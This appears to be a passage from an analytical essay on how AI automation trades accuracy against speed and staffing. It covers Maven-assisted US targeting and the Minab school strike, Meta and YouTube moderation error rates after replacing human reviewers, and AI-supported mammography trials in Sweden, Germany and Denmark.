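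An official's remark about earlier strikes is similarly ambiguous. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for American strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, the military had never before said this publicly about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Moore as also saying that "we've certainly had more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days". Moore may have been crediting the software, or may only have meant that the region had become more violent.

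In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Smart System reportedly matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises involve no real civilians, so they test speed much better than judgement.

CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its best evidence is a remark by Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, that staff used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, people can handle more targets and still spend more time thinking about each.

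Cukor's figures show roughly how far the argument holds. Suppose each target used to take 100 minutes of staff time, three of them for analysis, and the software now does all the collecting. The same staff can handle ten times as many targets and spend ten minutes analysing each, more than three times as long as before. At 50 times as many targets, they have two minutes for each, less than the original three. If the army keeps the number of targets constant and cuts the staff to a hundredth, one minute is left for each target. Cukor was speaking loosely and software cannot do all the collecting, so the real limits are probably lower.

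A tenfold increase therefore need not mean less careful checking, provided the military keeps its analysts and they use the time. The public record doesn't show whether this happened in Iran, because it doesn't include how many minutes were spent on each target. One officer Manson interviewed described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Even with the same care per target, a tenfold increase in strikes leads to more mistaken strikes unless the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument that a shortage of targets restrains armies also applies to the United States, although the American military had more than 1,000 targets ready on the first day.

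### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). NPR put the toll at more than 160 in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). Iranian health officials put it above 165, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

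The building was once part of a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images show that nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command.

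People had several chances to catch the mistake. An American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in 2019, but the note never reached the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that before the strike, officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The controllers of Pacific airspace made a similar mistake when they failed to act on software warnings.

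Sources disagree on how far AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. The article explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. But according to Torpey, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of a series of preventable failures.

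These accounts are compatible. The wrong label was years old and did not come from Maven's image recognition, so a more accurate model for spotting trucks would not have corrected it. But software that cuts planning from hours or days to minutes also gives planners fewer chances to look at a recent photograph and see a playground. Whether planners with more time would have looked is unknown. Older targeting methods have also led to such disasters, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg and Semafor may have had their own reasons for blaming software or colleagues.

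The Pentagon has not published its findings, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school's site had been struck. At the end of August, Central Command said the investigation was continuing.

In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command, told Congress that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties, only the one in Minab matched an American strike. If he is right, and if Minab was the only wrong target among more than 1,000 on the first day, less than 0.1% of that day's targets were wrong. A military could call that extraordinarily accurate, even though the one error would have killed more than 100 children.

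But Cooper's count is probably too low. Fadel and Bowman report that scores of incidents deserve at least an initial review, many of them involving Israeli strikes. The US and Israel had together carried out about 17,000 strikes. Just Security, an American legal forum, cites reports of at least 1,700 civilian casualties in Iran.

### Fewer people to protect civilians

While the military gained faster software, it lost most of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. The Pentagon had set up its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its staff watched who went in and out of a building to judge whether it was, say, a headquarters or a school. They estimated how many civilians were nearby and considered whether a smaller bomb would do. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against planned strikes.

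In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to shrink the civilian-protection programme or abolish it. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine chose the option that kept the most staff, and two rejected all the proposed cuts. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if it lost its team, but Hegseth cut the programme.

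| Civilian-protection staff | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 (ProPublica) or more than 150 (NPR) | about two dozen |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to function. Suppose its staff had spent 12 hours a day reviewing the first 1,000 targets during the 30 days before the war. A team of 16 could have spent nearly six hours on each target, while one person would have had about 22 minutes, which is hardly enough to observe who enters a building over a day.

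*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) provides the figures for the Center of Excellence, which trained personnel and collected data. The center also scrapped its database of civilian-harm records and began to develop an AI assistant to speed up assessments, according to an internal report that Turse obtained. An assistant could have let 40 people examine far more incidents, but with nine people it may only make up for some of the lost labour. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

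Hegseth would probably have cut the checkers with or without Maven, since he had long complained that lawyers and rules restricted soldiers too much. Nothing in the reporting supports the idea that the military cut them because its targeting had improved, which would be risk compensation on a large scale. Allam reports that the administration also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of people and things the military could attack. As in Somalia, the rules became looser at about the same time as the software spread, so nobody can separate their effects by comparing death counts.

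The record after the cuts is bad but hard to interpret. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. ProPublica attributes the same number to that spring's air campaign in Yemen, where two strikes caused most of the deaths. A total that depends so heavily on two strikes is weak evidence of any trend.

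In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, proposed restoring the programme at about 35% of its former size, with 70 full-time staff. The commanders endorsed the plan, which would give every regional command a civilian-protection team again, but Hegseth had not signed it by the end of August. The whole programme had cost about $80 million a year, while the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related platform.

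### AI that looks for civilians

Software that can find a soldier in the bushes could presumably also detect civilians, such as a child in a courtyard. A Palantir spokesperson, answering questions from Airwars and The Intercept, called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Civilian protection had become a focus of the company's message to Washington by November, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

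The US military did not use Maven in a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. One member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven said of such arguments in general that people who promise to save lives "don't really specify how".

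*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) tries to specify how AI could reduce civilian harm. It draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how military operations harmed civilians, so that developers would know which problems to solve. In one incident, a pilot had correct information about a threat but connected it with the wrong place, and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Software could in principle catch such a mistake by comparing the pilot's aim point with the reported position of the threat.

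Minab is an even better candidate, because a program that compared old and new satellite images of every building on the target list could have flagged the school's new walls, entrances and sports field. Checking thousands of sites this way would be tedious for people but is well suited to image recognition. The military would then be using AI to remove targets as well as to add them. But officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence, which suggests that a warning is of little use unless someone has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead.

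A detector for civilians should also have a lower threshold than a detector for targets, so that even faint signs of civilians stop an attack. A false alarm delays or cancels a strike, but a child the detector misses may die. Commanders under pressure to strike quickly would have an incentive to raise the threshold, because a sensitive detector would interrupt them constantly. Cameras also cannot see people indoors, and many of the people an air strike kills are inside the building it hits.

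More strikes could cancel the benefit of even a good detector. In the two years after Maven came to Somalia, about 32 strikes reportedly killed or injured civilians, compared with about nine in the two years before. If a detector had prevented half of those 32, the remaining 16 would still have exceeded the nine from the earlier period, when there were only 64 strikes in total.

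## Content removal at Meta and YouTube

Social media companies publish far more about their mistakes than armies do. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates how many posts it wrongly removes, and YouTube reports how many videos it restores after appeals. Both have also said publicly when they became more or less willing to remove content.

### How platforms count mistakes

A platform's software scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule, and the company can set two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the higher one, human reviewers look at posts between the two, and posts below the lower one stay up unless a user reports them. Raising the higher threshold reduces wrong removals, but it gives reviewers more work or leaves more harmful posts online.

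Meta estimates precision by having people relabel samples of removed posts, as it explains in *Precision* (2025). Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle any disagreement. The estimate covers most but not all of Meta's removals. Meta also publishes the estimated number of wrong removals, and acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that this number rises if the company removes more content at the same precision.

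Meta uses prevalence, the share of views that fall on content that breaks its rules, to measure the violations it misses, which precision does not cover. One threat seen by a million people therefore counts as much as a million threats seen by one person each. Prevalence depends on the rules, so if Meta stops banning an insult, prevalence falls even if users see the insult just as often. It also depends on the people who label the samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better training for these labelers raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook, although the amount of such content had not increased.

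Successful appeals are a third measure, but many people never appeal, and some never learn that the platform removed their post. Meta sent users notices for about 81% of qualifying Facebook removals in early 2024 and about 90% a year later, according to its *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025).

### YouTube without its reviewers

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube's software flagged videos and people checked many of them, clearing millions every quarter. When the pandemic sent reviewers home in 2020, YouTube could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove more videos by itself. It chose to remove more, knowing that more of the removals would be wrong, as it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

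The removal counts below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal counts come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 3.0 | 2.9 |
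| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Share of all removals that were wrong | not known | not known |
| Human checking | normal | much reduced |

Removals doubled, but restored videos nearly quadrupled. If the same fraction of wrongly removed videos were restored in both quarters, the share of removals that were mistakes nearly doubled. This estimate is rough at best. YouTube did not issue strikes, its formal penalties, for most videos it removed without human review, so their owners had less reason to appeal. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have led it to restore more videos. That June, the company also changed how it counts appeals, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

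YouTube went furthest on violent extremism and child safety, where it accepted lower accuracy and more than tripled its removals. The removed videos included some innocent dares and challenges.

Nothing suggests that the software had improved that spring. YouTube removed more by checking less, and it acknowledged that its systems were in some cases less accurate than people. The choice is still defensible for child safety, where leaving up one abusive video may do more harm than removing many harmless ones. It is harder to defend for political speech. As reviewers returned, YouTube sent them first to the areas where they would make the most difference, and said it was still working to make the software more accurate.

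### Meta raises the bar

Meta, by contrast, scaled back its content moderation in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that using automated systems to look for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks.

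Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them. It raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post. It relied more on user reports for less serious violations, and it gave some of its software additional signals. Only the additional signals were an accuracy gain, while the other changes made Meta more reluctant to remove posts or added checks. In the same month, Meta relaxed its rules on what people may say about topics such as immigration and gender.

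Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. Meta then began to publish worldwide figures. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave precision as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta still wrongly removed about 36.5 million pieces of content on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, a combined total of more than 570,000 a day.

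Meta's overall precision mostly measures how well it handles spam, which makes up most of what it removes, so the figure says little about how Meta treats political arguments. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta removed 366 million pieces of content for spam and 3.4 million for hateful conduct. If precision were 90% in both categories and then fell to 50% for hateful conduct, the number of pieces wrongly removed for hateful conduct would rise from 340,000 to 1.7 million, but combined precision would fall only from 90% to 89.6%.

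### Fewer removals or better ones

Critics doubt that Meta became much more accurate. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the number of mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Social Media Today, a trade publication, makes the same point about Meta's enforcement against bullying.

Higher precision does not prove them wrong, because a higher threshold alone could raise the old system's precision in the opening worked example from 27% to 58%, though it would also cause more misses. But better software can also reduce removals. In 2024 Meta removed less content for violence and incitement after updating its detection software to make it more accurate.

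Removal counts give a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. For example, if mistakes halved and removals fell by 28%, the error share fell by about 30%. The table repeats this calculation for several counts. The larger spam figure for late 2024 comes from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

| Type of removal | Earlier quarter | First quarter of 2025 | Change in volume | Fall in error share needed to halve mistakes |
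|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, removals that qualify for a notice | 1.1 billion (early 2024) | 790 million | −28% | 30% |
| Instagram, removals that qualify for a notice | 161 million (early 2024) | 169 million | +5% | 52% |
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million (early 2024) | 3.4 million | −54% | none |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million (early 2024) | 5.1 million | −35% | 23% |
| Spam | 436 million (early 2024) | 366 million | −16% | 40% |
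| Spam | 730 million (late 2024) | 366 million | −50% | almost none |

For hateful conduct, the drop in volume is large enough to halve mistakes even if precision did not improve. For Instagram as a whole, volume hardly changed, so any halving must have come from better precision. For spam, either explanation can fit, depending on the starting quarter. The counts are also worldwide, whereas Meta's claim of halved mistakes is about the United States, and most of them compare the quarter with a year earlier rather than with late 2024. They therefore don't show how much lower volume and better precision each contributed to the first halving.

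The later figures allow a somewhat firmer estimate. Before the change, 10% to 20% of removals were wrong, and by the third quarter of 2025 about 10% were wrong on Facebook. If the share started at 20%, better precision would have halved the number of mistakes, and volume must also have halved for mistakes to fall by 75%. If it started at 10%, precision did not improve, and volume must have fallen by 75%. So if the United States was like Facebook as a whole, lower volume explains at least half of the improvement. American precision may have been better than the worldwide figure, in which case lower volume explains less.

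Appeals data offer some support for Meta's account. The company reported that people appealed less content in early 2025 and that it restored less. It was notifying a larger share of users about removals than a year earlier, which by itself should have increased appeals. But fewer removals would also reduce appeals.

### What users saw instead

Higher thresholds can be expected to let more harmful content through, and they apparently did so for violent and graphic posts on Facebook. The figures for the end of 2025 are from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the latest figures are from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

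| Quarter | Share of Facebook views that fell on violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Second of 2025 | higher, figure not given | the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | mostly new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
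| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection software |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Such content rose from roughly one view in 1,500 to one in 500 over a year and a half. Some of that rise may be a measurement artifact, since the labelling changed in 2025, and wars or disasters lead people to post more violent footage. But Meta twice named its effort to reduce mistakes as a cause. After the second quarter of 2025, it gave its reviewers better guidance to limit the damage.

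Prevalence changed little in most other categories. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. By the third quarter, proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20%, according to Social Media Today, so Meta was relying more on users to report it. A platform that relies on reports will miss more if users cannot work out how to make them, and in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content were confusing (Çelebi, 2025, *EU says Facebook and Instagram violate the Digital Services Act*).

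The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change. Hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, it concluded, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. That could be true even if Meta's prevalence figures are correct, because Meta no longer counts some of the comments it used to ban. The group and Meta may also disagree about what is hateful, and a change in the definition isn't explained by a higher threshold or better software.

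### Language models replace reviewers

Meta first used large language models to reduce its reviewers' workload. In early 2025, the models took posts out of the review queue when they classified them as harmless with high confidence, which gave reviewers more time for posts more likely to break the rules. This is one way to use better software to make review more careful.

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the companies that supply reviewers. Meta (2026) said that in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and had an error rate more than 60% lower. They also found 5,000 attempts a day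 to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught.

A 60% lower error rate reduces wrong removals by less than 60% if the system also removes more posts. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts for solicitation, 100 of them wrongly. An AI system that finds twice as many real violations would correctly remove 1,800 posts. If 4% of its removals were wrong instead of 10%, it would also wrongly remove 75. Users would gain on both counts, but wrong removals would fall by only a quarter because total removals would nearly double.

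Solicitation was also an unusually favourable example. Meta later said that across its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. For the same 1,000 removals, that would mean 90 more correct removals and 13 fewer wrong ones. The change in staffing is much larger. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that language models had taken over about half of all review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of them in some categories by the end of the year.

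So Meta has divided the gain three ways, with modest reductions in misses and mistakes and a large reduction in human work. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to AI-first enforcement only where the AI has consistently outperformed its existing methods. That rule makes such a split likely, because it allows a model that is only slightly better than the reviewers to replace most of them. Meta could instead have kept the reviewers and had them check the cases the model found hardest, as Agarwal and colleagues recommended for fact-checking. That would probably have reduced mistakes further, but it would have cost more.

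Meta says people will still make the most complex decisions, but in November 2026 several employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and AI that struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one who said it had become much harder to reach anyone at Meta who could fix a wrong decision. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. That figure measures coverage, and Meta's overall precision figures do not show how often the AI is wrong in individual languages such as Amharic or Tagalog.

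At the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's error share was therefore about 8%, down from as much as 13% in the third quarter of 2025. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. The results published so far do not show a collapse, but they predate the employees' complaints by several months, and moderation may have got worse after June.

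The drop in nudity also coincided with a change in measurement. In March, Meta said it had begun using AI to estimate prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models both remove content and measure what remains, they may miss the same content. A coded phrase that neither model detects, for example, would stay online and go uncounted.

Automation changes how mistakes happen as well as how often. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee argued mistakes can occur on a greater scale because software works faster than people. A fault in shared software can affect millions of users at once, while a tired reviewer's mistakes are limited to one queue. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta called "a very brief period". A quarterly average smooths out such a spike, so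 precision for the quarter can look normal despite a brief surge in wrong removals.

### Who corrects the mistakes

Wrong removals do less harm if users can get them reversed quickly. Meta said in March 2026 that a person would make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake, and often the only way to appeal was through more AI. Both could be true if few appeals reach a person. An appeal to a similar model is a weak check, because that model may repeat the original mistake for the same reason.

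The European Union's Digital Services Act also lets users take disputes to independent bodies, and it requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation. The reliability of these rates depends on how a company counts errors. One that counts only the removals it reverses after appeals, for instance, leaves out every mistake that nobody challenged.

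One of the independent bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms wrong far more often than Meta's precision figures would suggest. From November 2024 to August 2025, it overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). This is not an error rate for all removals, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain. The figure also covers complaints about suspended accounts and harmful content that platforms left up, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains. If 10% of removals are wrong, selection alone would explain the figure only if people whose posts were wrongly removed were about 27 times as likely to bring a case as other people whose posts were removed. That is plausible if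 most removals are spam, since spammers have little reason to appeal. But precision may also be much lower for the arguments and opinions that people care enough to defend.

Meta created its Oversight Board to review the company's decisions. In 2021 the board criticised Meta for wrongly removing an Instagram post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, and recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their content and why. Better notices help to expose mistakes, since people can only appeal against a removal they know about. In late 2025 the board agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. Someone can lose years of posts and contacts through one wrong decision to disable an account.

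The elections of autumn 2026 showed that average accuracy is a poor measure of the most serious mistakes. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles. A precision figure would give this suspension no more weight than the deletion of a harmless comment. In Brazil, Meta's automatic translation changed a comment calling the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. Neither case is known to involve the new language-model reviewers, and the translation error was not a removal.

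Brazil's electoral court then ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally. Wallace reports that Meta replied with a list of 17 measures. One of them brought back human checking, so that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

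## AI-supported breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists check every woman's breast screening images. With AI, a programme can use just one radiologist in most cases. Swedish researchers tested the effect of this change in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, and followed them for two years to find cancers that screening had missed.

### Two readers, recalls and interval cancers

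A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Under double reading, two radiologists each judge whether it looks suspicious, and doubtful cases go to a discussion. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more images and sometimes a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer, and their recalls are called false positives.

The second radiologist catches a few cancers that the first overlooks. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. By that estimate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 examinations for each extra cancer found.

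A programme cannot count missed cancers at the time of screening, because doctors do no further tests on women whose images look normal. Instead, it counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers screening finds. When radiologists review the earlier mammograms, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers already show highly suspicious signs. Many of the rest were invisible or had not yet grown, so even a perfect reader could not prevent every interval cancer.

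### How the software sorts examinations

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used software called Transpara, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists made every decision, but they had instructions to recall the women in the top 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false.

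Lång and colleagues show how well this sorting worked among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

*The software gave no score for another 306 examinations, which went to standard reading.*

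The second radiologist therefore saw only 7% of the examinations, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the scores, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. In effect, this sets a different threshold for each risk group, which is sensible if the scores are sound. It also risks automation bias, since a radiologist who sees a score of 2 may barely look at the images. False positives did not rise in the trial, but Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could develop over time.

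### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening among 53,043 women with AI, compared with 262 among 52,872 without it. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

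Recalls rose from 1,027 without AI to 1,110 with it, while false positives barely changed, from 765 to 772. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so roughly nine in ten of the added recalls found cancer. Van der Waal and colleagues estimated that if Dutch radiologists simply lowered their threshold for recall, only about 3% of the added recalls would find cancer. Radiologists with the software were therefore better at telling women with cancer from women without it, since a lower threshold cannot explain the Swedish result.

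They did this with 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. The readings were not timed, but at 50 examinations an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's work.

The trial has some limits. All the readings took place at one unit, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The radiologists also knew which group each woman was in, but each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read, so the keenest users of AI could not choose the AI group.

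### How much worse the AI group could be

MASAI's main test was whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading on interval cancers, meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed beforehand. AI could pass without reducing interval cancers. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than under double reading, and explained it by the "interplay" between interval cancers and reading workload. Like aviation's target level of safety, the margin put a number on the harm they would tolerate. For the AI group, it would have meant about 19 extra interval cancers in exchange for some 48,000 fewer readings.

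By December 2025 all the women had completed two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

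The trial passed narrowly. If both groups had had the same interval cancer rate, the confidence interval would have stretched to about 1.33 and the trial would have failed its own test, because interval cancers are too rare for 106,000 women to give a precise answer. The result also doesn't show that AI reduced missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases", but there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in five.

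Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The rise is statistically significant but adds less evidence than it seems to. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the rise therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and would appear even if none of them would ever have caused harm.

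The extra missed cancers that a margin allows can also add up if programmes use it repeatedly. If the next trial compares an even leaner procedure with MASAI's and again allows 20% more interval cancers, the two steps together could permit 44% more than under double reading, even though each procedure passed its trial. Cook and Rasmussen describe the same kind of drift in hospitals that move their informal safety line a little at a time. Programmes can avoid this by continuing to compare new procedures with double reading, but that gets harder once they have stopped using it.

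### Germany and Denmark

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software. Two radiologists continued to read every examination. The software tagged about 57% of examinations, those it rated least suspicious, as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

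The alert appeared in 2,233 cases. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the AI group. It is unusual for added cases to have a higher yield than average. It happened here because radiologists had overlooked these cases for reasons that had little to do with risk. The doctors Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied made the same kind of error when they left high-risk patients untested.

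PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without. After the correction, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (5.7% to 30.8%) and recall was 2.5% lower, though the difference in recall could be chance. Before the correction, detection was only 8% higher with AI, and recall was also higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers tried several other methods and got similar results, but the finding on recall depends heavily on the correction.

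In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compare women screened before and after Denmark's Capital Region introduced Transpara in November 2021. They report that cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings. At first, a single radiologist read examinations that scored up to 5, and in May 2022 the programme extended this to scores up to 7.

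Of the three sets of figures, these are the best on false positives but the least reliable. The median time since a woman's last screening rose 18%, from 845 days before AI to 993 days with it, and detection also rose 18%. Cancers had more time to grow, so part of the rise in detection would probably have happened without AI. Waiting time may not explain all of it, because among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection still rose from 0.64% to 0.96% (Vejborg 2026, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*).

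The fall in recalls also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Vejborg, who heads the programme, gives a recall rate of 2.5% for 2018 to 2020, 3.09% for the year or so just before AI, and 2.46% with AI. Recall with AI was almost the same as in the 2018 to 2020 screening round.

### Three ways of dividing the gain

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Capital Region, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
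| Comparison | randomised | radiologists chose | before and after |
| Women without AI / with AI | 52,872 / 53,043 | 201,079 / 260,739 | 60,751 / 58,246 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 → 6.4 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 7.0 → 8.2 |
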